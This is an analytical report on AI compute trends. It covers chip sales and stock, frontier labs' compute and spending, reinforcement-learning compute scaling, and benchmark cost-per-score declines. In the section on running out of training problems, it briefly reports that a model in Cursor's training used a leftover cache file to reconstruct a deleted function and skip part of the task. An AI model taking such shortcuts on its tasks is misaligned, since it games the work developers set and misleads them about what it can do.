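Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company revenue, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports, and converts each type of chip to H100-equivalents. The totals below are sums of its estimates for the third quarter of each year. The last column includes only manufacturers with data for both years.

| Third quarter of | H100-equivalents sold | Growth in total | Growth, same manufacturers |
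|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.07 million | | |
| 2023 | 0.39 million | 5.3× | 4.6× |
| 2024 | 1.36 million | 3.5× | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 3.89 million | 2.9× | 2.9× |

The correction is needed because data on Google's chips begin in late 2022, and data on Amazon's, AMD's and Huawei's chips begin in 2024. Epoch AI says Amazon, AMD and Huawei accounted for less than 10% of production at the start of 2024, but in its own table they make up about 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of that year. Adding them to the data late may therefore make growth since 2022 look faster than it was.

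Two growth rates for chip sales are cited. The first is 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×, and comes from a line fitted to quarterly sales. People often mistake it for growth in the installed stock because Epoch AI describes it as growth in total available computing capacity. The second, more recent rate is 2.5× a year since 2024. The two differ mainly because the first includes 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and sales grew roughly 6× by Epoch AI's estimate.

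For projections, 2.5× is the better starting point, since the surge of 2023 is unlikely to repeat. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence isn't statistically significant and the slowdown could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July 2026. Shipments of Google's chips were growing much faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments through Google's supplier Broadcom doubled in one quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

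These figures measure chips' theoretical performance. H100-equivalents compare peak speeds at 8-bit precision, and Epoch AI calls them an imperfect proxy for performance in practice. For example, they are a poor guide to memory speed, which usually limits decoding.

Chips also have to be installed before a laboratory can use them. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that this took about three months, and later that it had cut the time to weeks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those would have been running by then if the delay between sale and use was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

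### How the stock follows its additions

The stock of installed chips is the sum of all past additions minus retired chips. Its growth rate can differ from the growth rate of new sales only temporarily.

According to Epoch AI, the world stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents sold, so about 13.3 million were added that year. The next table shows the stock in later years if additions grow 2.5× every year and nobody retires any chips.

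| Year | New H100-equivalents | Stock at end of year | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 million | 20 million | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 33 million | 53 million | 2.67× |
| 2027 | 83 million | 137 million | 2.56× |
| 2028 | 208 million | 345 million | 2.52× |
| 2029 | 521 million | 866 million | 2.51× |

After two years, the stock's growth rate is within 3% of 2.5×, because additions growing this fast soon far outnumber the earlier chips. By the end of 2027, chips sold up to 2025 make up only 15% of the stock. The size of the original stock therefore has almost no effect on how fast the number of chips grows, though it does affect the number itself.

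For the stock of chips to triple every year, annual additions must also triple, so the tripling in 2025 can't continue for long if sales grow only 2.5× a year. If sales instead stayed flat at 13.3 million a year from 2026, the stock would still grow 1.67× in the first year and 1.4× in the second. Epoch AI ignores chip retirements because growth has been so fast, but they would start to matter at these slower rates.

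### What the laboratories have

OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory to have disclosed its capacity over several years. Its capacity was about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Because these figures are rounded to the nearest tenth, capacity could have grown anywhere from 2.2× to 4.3× in 2024 and from 2.8× to 3.5× in 2025.

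Newer chips do more computing per watt, so power capacity alone doesn't determine computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts OpenAI's power capacity to computing power by assuming that the capacity added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia had sold shortly before. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its server and other equipment. A chip in Nvidia's GB200 system needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of the newer chips provides about 1.8 times as much computing power. This method puts OpenAI at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

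OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, provides a separate estimate of its computing power. Dividing spending by the rental prices of the time, Epoch AI gets 506,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2024 and 1.64 million for the end of 2025. The 2024 figure is about 30% higher than the estimate from power, while the 2025 figure is almost the same. OpenAI's computing power therefore grew 3.2× in 2025 based on spending and 4.5× based on power.

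The figures for other laboratories involve more guesswork.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 615,000 | 3.0× |
| All five | 1.47 million | 6.13 million | 4.2× |

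The 2025 figure for Anthropic rests on an estimate of 1.4 GW in a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. Google and Meta own far more chips than their frontier laboratories use, since both also run advertising systems and Google rents computers to customers. Epoch AI assumes each laboratory gets around half of its parent's chips. Epoch AI's 90% interval for DeepMind at the end of 2025 is 1.0 million to 2.5 million.

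Even so, these five laboratories together probably increased their computing power about fourfold in 2025. That is faster than the world stock grew and close to the fivefold growth rate for training runs. This is some evidence that the long-run trend in training compute was real, although the size of the largest known run grew much less over the same period.

### What they spend, and on what

The growth rates of 4× a year for Anthropic's compute spending and 3× for OpenAI's are averages, and growth varied widely from year to year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its reported cloud spending grew only 2.7× from 2024 to 2025, from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion. OpenAI's grew 2.4× in 2025, and the company planned to roughly triple it in 2026, to $50 billion.

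Computing power should normally grow faster than spending, because price-performance improves. If spending grew 3× and price-performance grew 1.35×, computing power would grow about 4×, much like OpenAI's recent growth. But chips have been unusually scarce in 2026.

Anthropic's accounts show how compute scarcity raises costs. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as saying that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. If the $5 billion is part of the nearly $10 billion that Epoch AI counts, about half of the quarter's compute spending was at these higher prices. This contributed to a large rise in the company's total costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that they rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5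 billion in one quarter, though $2 billion of this was a charge for matching employees' donations.

One rental deal suggests how much prices have risen. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026. If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, at about $4.50 an hour each. In August 2025 the price under three-year contracts was between $1.30 and $1.60. The terms aren't identical, but the difference is far too large to treat spending in 2026 as a direct measure of computing power. Anthropic's spending grew fourfold, but its compute may have grown by less.

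Only part of compute spending goes to developing models. The table shows how some companies split this spending between research and development (R&D), which includes training, and inference for users.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | about 71% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
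| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese laboratories, are the most reliable because they come from documents published for their share sales. Epoch AI derived Anthropic's figures from press reports of its internal projections and calls them "somewhat speculative". OpenAI's figures also come from press reports.

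OpenAI's total compute spending more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, but the R&D portion rose only about 1.6×, while the inference portion rose about 4×. A company's total compute spending can therefore grow much faster than its training budget. This could help explain why the largest known training run grew so little after early 2025, while laboratories were adding chips faster than ever.

According to Longterm Wiki's summary of Epoch AI's analysis, most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 probably went to experiments and to training models that it didn't release. A laboratory could make its next big training run much larger by doing fewer experiments, without buying more chips. It could do this only a few times before it had no more compute to move from experiments.

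### When laboratories run out of room

If frontier laboratories' computing capacity grows faster than the world's, their share of the total must rise. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, or 18% of the 16 million probably in operation worldwide. All five laboratories in the table above had about 38%.

In Epoch AI's article, Josh You considers two laboratories that together start with 20% of the world's AI compute. Their compute grows 4× a year while the world's grows 3×, so their share rises by a factor of 4/3 each year. After five years it is 20% × (4/3)⁵, or 84%, which he rounds to about 80%. The table adds a second case, in which the world's stock of compute grows only 2.5× a year, the rate at which chip sales have grown since 2024.

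| Years from start | Share if world grows 3× | Share if world grows 2.5× |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | impossible (131%) |
| 5 | 84% | |

The two laboratories would need more than the entire world stock within six years in the first case and within four in the second. The stock's growth rate must converge on that of sales, so the second case is more realistic unless sales growth picks up again. If all five frontier laboratories grew at 4× from their combined 38% share, they would exceed the world stock sooner, in a little over three years in the first case and about two in the second.

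Josh You calls his calculation a naive illustration, and the laboratories might not get that far. Google and Meta have other profitable uses for their chips, and demand for freely downloadable models such as DeepSeek's may also be growing. But the leaders can gain share without other companies losing computing power. In the 3× case, everyone else's computing power grows in each of the five years, though only by 1.28× in the last. Anthropic's rental of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in 2026 shows that a laboratory can take over a competitor's chips if it is willing to pay enough.

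Once the laboratories can no longer grow faster than the world stock of chips, either they slow to its growth rate or chip production has to speed up greatly, which would be very expensive. The large cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. With price-performance improving by 1.35× a year, that spending buys 2.3× as much new computing power each year, close to the observed 2.5×. Growth of 4× a year would require spending to triple every year.

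Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and then tripled each year, it would reach $9 trillion in 2029. Josh You thinks growth on that scale would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues from Anthropic's case that financing may not be the immediate obstacle, but the limit a few years later would remain. Josh You doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly in 2029, because even with flat spending the stock of chips would keep growing for years and chips would keep improving.

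A single training run has more room to grow than a whole laboratory's computing does, because it starts from a tiny share of the world's AI chips. The world stock, equivalent to 20 million H100s, would perform about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP if it ran for a year at 40% of peak 8-bit speed. Astra's estimated training compute is 0.2% of that. If the largest run grew 5× a year and the world stock 2.5×, this share would double every year, and after about nine years one run would need every AI chip in the world for a full year.

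## What laboratories disclosed about reinforcement-learning compute

The compute estimates so far treat each training run as a single total. Since late 2024, laboratories have increased the compute for reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning faster than any other part of that total. RL compute started out so small that they could multiply it many times without adding much to the cost of training. The few figures they have published show roughly when that stopped being possible.

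### How one step of RL uses compute

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes its setup in enough detail to count the operations. At each step the model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems, for a total of 768 attempts. Each attempt can have up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution, so one step can produce up to about 11 million tokens.

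A program then checks the answers and scores each attempt relative to the others on the same problem. If a correct answer earns one point and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. These scores are used to update the model, which then writes new attempts. The longest run in the study had 7,400 steps.

At 2N FLOP to write each token and 6N to train on it, a full-length step for a model with 8 billion parameters takes

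8 × 8 billion × 11 million ≈ 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

If the attempts were 500 tokens long, the step would take about 1/29 of that. Longer reasoning therefore increases the compute needed to train a model as well as to run it.

Some methods also use a reference model to stop the trained model drifting too far from where it started, and *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts another 2N per token for this. Scoring can also take a lot of compute. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model under several scoring systems. The best runs used about 72% of their compute to update parameters when a simple program did the scoring, but only about 44% when a separate 7-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, because the judge itself used part of the compute.

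*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) also assumes lower chip utilisation when a model generates attempts during RL than in ordinary training, so RL can take a larger share of a laboratory's chip time than of its FLOP.

Many attempts are also useless. If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from them. This happens more often as the model improves, so developers have to find harder problems, which tend to need longer attempts. For example, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, by the coding company Cursor, the model it released in May 2026 began to solve most of its training problems, and the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. A single attempt can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

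### The published figures

Before reasoning models, RL was a negligible part of training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 5,000 GPU-hours for all post-training, out of 2.788 million in total. DeepSeek then used RL to train a reasoning model, R1-Zero, starting from V3. This RL training took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the GPU-hours used to pretrain V3.

Ege Erdil, writing from outside DeepSeek, had estimated that the RL for R1, the better-known model released alongside R1-Zero, took 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, around 20% of the cost of pretraining. R1-Zero's RL cost $200,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumes in its V3 report, and it took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP if the GPUs ran at 30% of peak speed. Erdil's estimate was for a different model, but it was probably still several times too high.

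In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that spending on reinforcement learning was "small for all players" and that increasing it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for "huge gains". He added that companies were working quickly to raise it to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

When it released o3 in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* concludes that the training figure almost certainly refers to RL compute alone. OpenAI had shown a chart of scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, in which an early version of o1 scored about 25% with 10,000 times less compute than o3. A model with so little compute in total, including pretraining, could hardly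 have scored that high. OpenAI gave no absolute amounts, so we can't work out the size of o3's RL stage from the tenfold increase.

Three months later, at the launch of Grok 4, xAI showed a chart in which RL used about as much compute as pretraining. In 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reported that the company had scaled up RL 20-fold on the same base model, and that post-training had used more compute than the base model's pretraining.

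| Model | Released | RL or post-training, relative to pretraining | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% | DeepSeek's GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% | DeepSeek's GPU-hours |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 2025 | under 1% | Epoch AI, from Nvidia's GPU-hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 2025 | under 0.01% | Epoch AI, from Microsoft's training details |
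| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 100% | xAI's chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | late 2025 | over 10% | DeepSeek's statement |
| Composer 1.5 | 2026 | over 100% | Cursor's statement |

The very low figures for Nvidia's Nemotron and Microsoft's Phi-4 are misleading. Nvidia first trained its model on reasoning generated by R1, and Microsoft used reasoning from o3-mini, so both benefited from RL done by other companies. Cursor's figure is also hard to compare with xAI's, because a company that starts from a modest base model can pass 100% with far less compute than xAI needed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published no comparable shares.

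### Why the tenfold jumps had to end

In May 2025, Josh You argued that RL compute could not keep growing at the rate seen between o1 and o3. A tenfold increase in RL compute adds little to total training compute while RL is a small part of it, but adds a lot once RL uses as much compute as pretraining.

| RL relative to pretraining, before and after | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|
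| 1% to 10% | 1.09× |
| 10% to 100% | 1.8× |
| 100% to 1,000% | 5.5× |
| 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2× |

Tenfold growth every three to five months is 250-fold to 10,000-fold growth a year. Josh You put growth in total training compute at about fourfold a year. At these rates, RL compute would catch up with the largest training runs in 11 to 20 months if it started a thousand times below them, or in 7 to 13 months if it started a hundred times below. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute. You thought this slowdown would probably happen by 2026.

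xAI seems to have got there in July 2025, if its chart is accurate. Suppose half of the 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for Grok 4 went on RL. Another 14 months of tenfold growth every four months would have taken RL to about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP by September 2026, which is more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could perform in a year. GPT-6 Astra came out that month, and even the high estimate of its total training compute, 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is only about 12 times Grok 4's assumed RL compute.

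The fast phase of RL compute growth ended roughly when Josh You expected. The largest laboratories don't publish how they divide compute between RL and pretraining, so it is unknown whether RL compute has since settled at fourfold growth a year. But Cursor's plans fit his argument. After raising RL compute above pretraining compute on another developer's base model, the company is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

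Josh You also warned that developers might run out of suitable problems before they ran out of chips. Cursor's experience suggests that developers can generate more problems, but must do so carefully. In one type of task, Cursor deletes a feature from a working program and asks the model to rebuild it. The model once found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted function had looked like, which let it avoid part of the problem.

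### How GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably the first numbered GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI explains why with hypothetical round numbers. If OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training, tripling pretraining would have cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would have cost only another $4 million. Epoch AI thinks that, with the new reasoning methods, the extra $4 million would have improved the model at least as much as the extra $400 million.

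These methods also let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining, though Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate. A developer could then match the $202 million model for $22 million. Raising post-training spending tenfold, to $20 million, would bring the total to $40 million. The developer would be spending ten times as much on RL as was spent for GPT-4.5, but 80% less overall.

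OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but a larger model makes it more expensive to generate each attempt and to run the experiments needed to get RL working well. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI also lacked enough good post-training data and was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base model. If that is right, 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's flagship models came from post-training alone.

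The size of the drop is uncertain. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, that is 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This range supports the higher of Epoch AI's two estimates for the model, 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Although the final run was smaller, Epoch AI thinks the total for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

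The episode also shows that training compute can follow different trends for the largest models and the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute of the largest known run grew about 24-fold. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that this would change and that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5, because further increases in RL would no longer be cheap. The prediction seems to have been right, since the central estimate of Astra's training compute is about 4.5 times the higher figure for GPT-4.5.

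### Whether RL scales worse than pretraining

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that RL was worthwhile only while it used little compute. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot AIME scores against compute on a logarithmic scale, each over a range of about 100×. Letting the model reason for longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while using more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

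At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take about 3.6 orders of magnitude of compute. In OpenAI's later chart for o3, the score rises from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude, which implies 3.9 for the same gain. Ord rounds this to four, so 10,000 times more RL compute would raise the score as much as 100 times more inference compute, and ten times more RL compute would raise it as much as about three times more inference compute. This fits the comparison between o1 and o3, since o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3.

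He then compares this with pretraining compute, which grew about 100-fold with each GPT generation up to GPT-4. Earlier research suggests that a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute improves performance about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. If RL compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same gain, an improvement the size of a GPT generation would take a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute.

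Ord thinks laboratories had already increased RL about a millionfold by October 2025, while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that total by about a million. He calculates that for Grok 4 this would take five new data centres for every GPU xAI had used, and five years of the world's electricity. He calls this infeasible, and it plainly is for the next few years. At fivefold growth a year, a millionfold increase takes 8.6 years, while the 100-fold increase that pretraining needs for a GPT generation takes 2.9.

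These conclusions depend heavily on slopes read from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, as Epoch AI pointed out in February 2026. Better algorithms could also make the slope steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method had more than twice the slope of a common older one, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope would halve the orders of magnitude needed, so Ord's estimate of the RL increase required for a GPT-sized improvement would fall from 1,000,000-fold to 1,000-fold. At fivefold annual growth, that increase would take 4.3 years.

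The same experiments give a reason to distrust any straight line over such a long range. For a fixed model and set of problems, Khatri and colleagues found that performance follows an S-shaped curve:

share of the possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute, C_mid is the compute that achieves half the gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the gain and a hundred times achieves 99%, so the second tenfold increase adds only 8% of the gain. This looks worse for RL than Ord's straight line, but the ceiling can be raised. Computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised it from a pass rate of 52% to 61%, and larger models also had higher ceilings.

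Ord links the poor returns to how little a model learns from each attempt. An attempt of many thousands of tokens may receive just one score, and he estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. If this disadvantage were constant, RL would need more compute to reach any given level of performance, but the slope would be no shallower. The slope becomes shallower only if the disadvantage grows, as it does when attempts get longer during training. In DeepSeek's R1 work, attempts lengthened from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over about 8,000 steps. If length increases in proportion to the number of steps, total compute increases with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. Developers can limit this by capping the length of attempts, as Khatri and colleagues did, though harder problems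 may need the extra length.

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that much of the benefit of RL comes from models making good use of longer outputs, which users then have to pay for. But it also says that RL lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any number of tokens, so Ord's comparison of RL with inference understates the value of RL. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord expects laboratories to keep using RL, but to return to pretraining for some of their gains and combine it with RL and inference.

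Studies don't yet agree on how best to divide compute between pretraining and RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that RL should take a larger share as the total budget grows. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for RL rises at first and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share. Neither result comes from work near the scale of a frontier run.

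The disagreement matters less over ten years than it seems to. If RL's share of training compute rose from 50% to 90% in that time, RL compute would grow only about 6% a year faster than total training compute. Its growth will therefore depend almost entirely on how fast the total grows.

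## Benchmark measurements of tokens per answer and cost per score

Reinforcement learning encourages longer outputs, which are easiest to measure on benchmarks because many models answer the same questions. Testers also record a score, so they can calculate what an answer of a given quality costs.

### The same model with and without reasoning

The cleanest comparisons test a single model with reasoning switched on and off, since nothing else about the model changes. In Epoch AI's benchmark runs, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early model with this option, generated 10 to 20 times more output tokens with "extended thinking" than without it, depending on how much reasoning it did. Google's Gemini 3 Flash used 160 million tokens on a suite of benchmarks with reasoning and 7.4 million without it, a factor of about 22.

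Comparisons between different models are less controlled, but they give ratios of the same order of magnitude. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that OpenAI's o1 generated more than 44 million tokens on seven popular benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while GPT-4o generated about 5.5 million. The o1 run cost $2,767, or roughly $63 per million tokens generated.

Answers can get longer even when reasoning is off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A customer who switched to the newer model and turned on extended thinking would therefore have used 20 to 60 times as many output tokens on the same questions.

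Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have needed about ten times as much pretraining compute to match Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores, though individual estimates ranged from 1× to 100×. Reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, and because their effects multiply, each was worth a factor of about three. So using 10 to 20 times more output tokens improved Claude's scores about as much as tripling pretraining compute would have. This assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed.

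*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the top-scoring models at different levels of inference compute. In this comparison, the gain from each additional token shrinks as models use more tokens, and performance eventually levels off.

### Whether answers keep getting longer

A developer can add reasoning to a model only once, so a 20-fold difference between reasoning on and off is not a yearly growth rate. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) provides data for a rough yearly estimate by combining 21,024 posted prices, covering 3,208 models and 86 providers, with benchmark scores. Over 2025 and 2026, the price of a token from a model of constant quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or a factor of 2.1. The price of a completed task, however, stopped falling because reasoning models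 used more and more tokens. If the two results cover the same months, tokens per task must have grown by at least 2.1× a year to offset the lower token price.

That is a market-wide average. Individual developers have also made their models more concise. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

The FrontierMath comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5.2 also depends on the reasoning-effort setting. Epoch AI ran o4-mini at high effort and GPT-5.2 at low effort. Both scored about 27%, but o4-mini used 43 million tokens and GPT-5.2 used 5 million. At a higher setting, GPT-5.2 would use more tokens and presumably score higher, so whether its answers are longer or shorter than o4-mini's depends on the score the user wants.

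At the rate of change over those eight months, the tokens needed to reach a fixed score would fall about 25-fold in a year, and the cost about 5-fold. A single pair of models isn't enough to establish a trend, but the cost figure is in line with the broader price studies described below.

Token counts also differ a lot between models available at the same time. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, use more tokens than closed ones on similar tasks. Their low prices per token therefore make them look cheaper to use than they are.

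*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such differences change which model is cheaper. It tested eight reasoning models on nine tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions and programming. In 21.8% of the 252 comparisons between two models on the same task, the model with the lower listed price cost more in total, in the worst case 28 times more.

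### Holding performance constant

*The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, is the most detailed published attempt to measure how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls. They took token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs and prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website, using the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They counted each change in a model's price as a new observation.

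The measurements come from three benchmarks. GPQA Diamond contains PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. OTIS Mock AIME has practice problems for the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified requires models to fix real software bugs. GPQA Diamond had the most data, with 138 observations of 93 models, while SWE-bench Verified had only 21 observations of 19 models.

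For each benchmark, they fitted this equation:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit of a score p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient b measures how much more a better score costs, and c measures how the cost of the same score changes over time.

The main results use only models on the price-performance frontier. They exclude a model if an earlier one scored higher and cost less, because a customer who cared only about cost and score would never choose the later one.

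| Benchmark | Observations on the frontier | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Yearly fall, open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 4.6× |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 42 | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 4.7× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | no estimate |

The interval for SWE-bench includes 1×, which is consistent with no decline in the cost of fixing bugs at a given success rate. The evidence for a fast decline in cost is much stronger for exam questions than for practical software work.

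When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the fall on GPQA was slower, at 3.8× a year. They don't think this means progress was slower in general, because many developers were optimising for something else, such as speed or abilities that these benchmarks don't test.

The rate of decline also varied with the score. The price fell 31-fold a year among models in the highest band of GPQA scores, but only 1.7-fold a year among those in the lowest.

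### How much comes from better algorithms

Prices can fall because providers need less computation, because computation costs less, or because providers cut their profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues separate these causes using open-weight models. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They therefore attribute the difference between the price trend for all models and the trend for open-weight models to shrinking margins. They then divide the open-weight trend by the yearly fall in hardware costs and call what remains algorithmic progress.

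| Source of the yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.15× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Better algorithms (remainder) | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The two estimates for algorithms agree closely, although both have wide intervals (1.5× to 6.8× for GPQA and 1.4× to 7.9× for AIME). "Algorithms" here includes better training data, distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) and mixture-of-experts designs.

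Gundlach and colleagues make a small error in their hardware figure, but it doesn't matter. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, which divides the cost of a fixed amount of computation by 1.3. They treat it as a 30% fall in cost, which is a factor of 1.43. Using 1.3× would raise the algorithmic part to about 3.6×, while Epoch AI's newer hardware estimate of 1.49× would lower it to about 3.1×.

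The estimate for competition is much less reliable. The same companies sell the same models for mathematics and science, so it isn't clear why margins would have shrunk 2.5-fold a year for mathematics and hardly at all for science. Closed models may have improved faster at mathematics, in which case part of the effect that the second column attributes to competition came from better algorithms that open-weight developers didn't have.

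The threefold rate also applies only to the most economical open-weight models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA score fell just 1.2× a year, and the uncertainty interval includes the possibility that it didn't fall at all.

### Newer and conflicting estimates

Epoch AI has since estimated a faster decline. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13× a year. In their summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give separate rates of 7× to 10× a year for games and puzzles and 16× to 19× for mathematics. They also extend the 13× rate back to late 2021, using coarser evidence.

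They also find that prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. The price drops 66% a quarter (75× a year) at first, and 32% a quarter (4.7× a year) two years later. They suggest this is because companies can briefly charge a premium for something no other model can do, until competitors catch up. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the highest scores got cheaper the fastest. Compounding the 13× rate over a decade would therefore overstate the price decline for any one level of performance, since the decline slows to about a third of that rate after two years.

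Roodman and Bye's most striking example is a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, which cost an average of 30 cents a question with o3 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna just under 18 months later, a 725-fold drop. They count from January 31, 2025, as o3's release date, but OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini that day and o3 in April. With either date, the cost fell at least 80-fold a year. That rate comes from the first months of a new performance level and is well above their own average.

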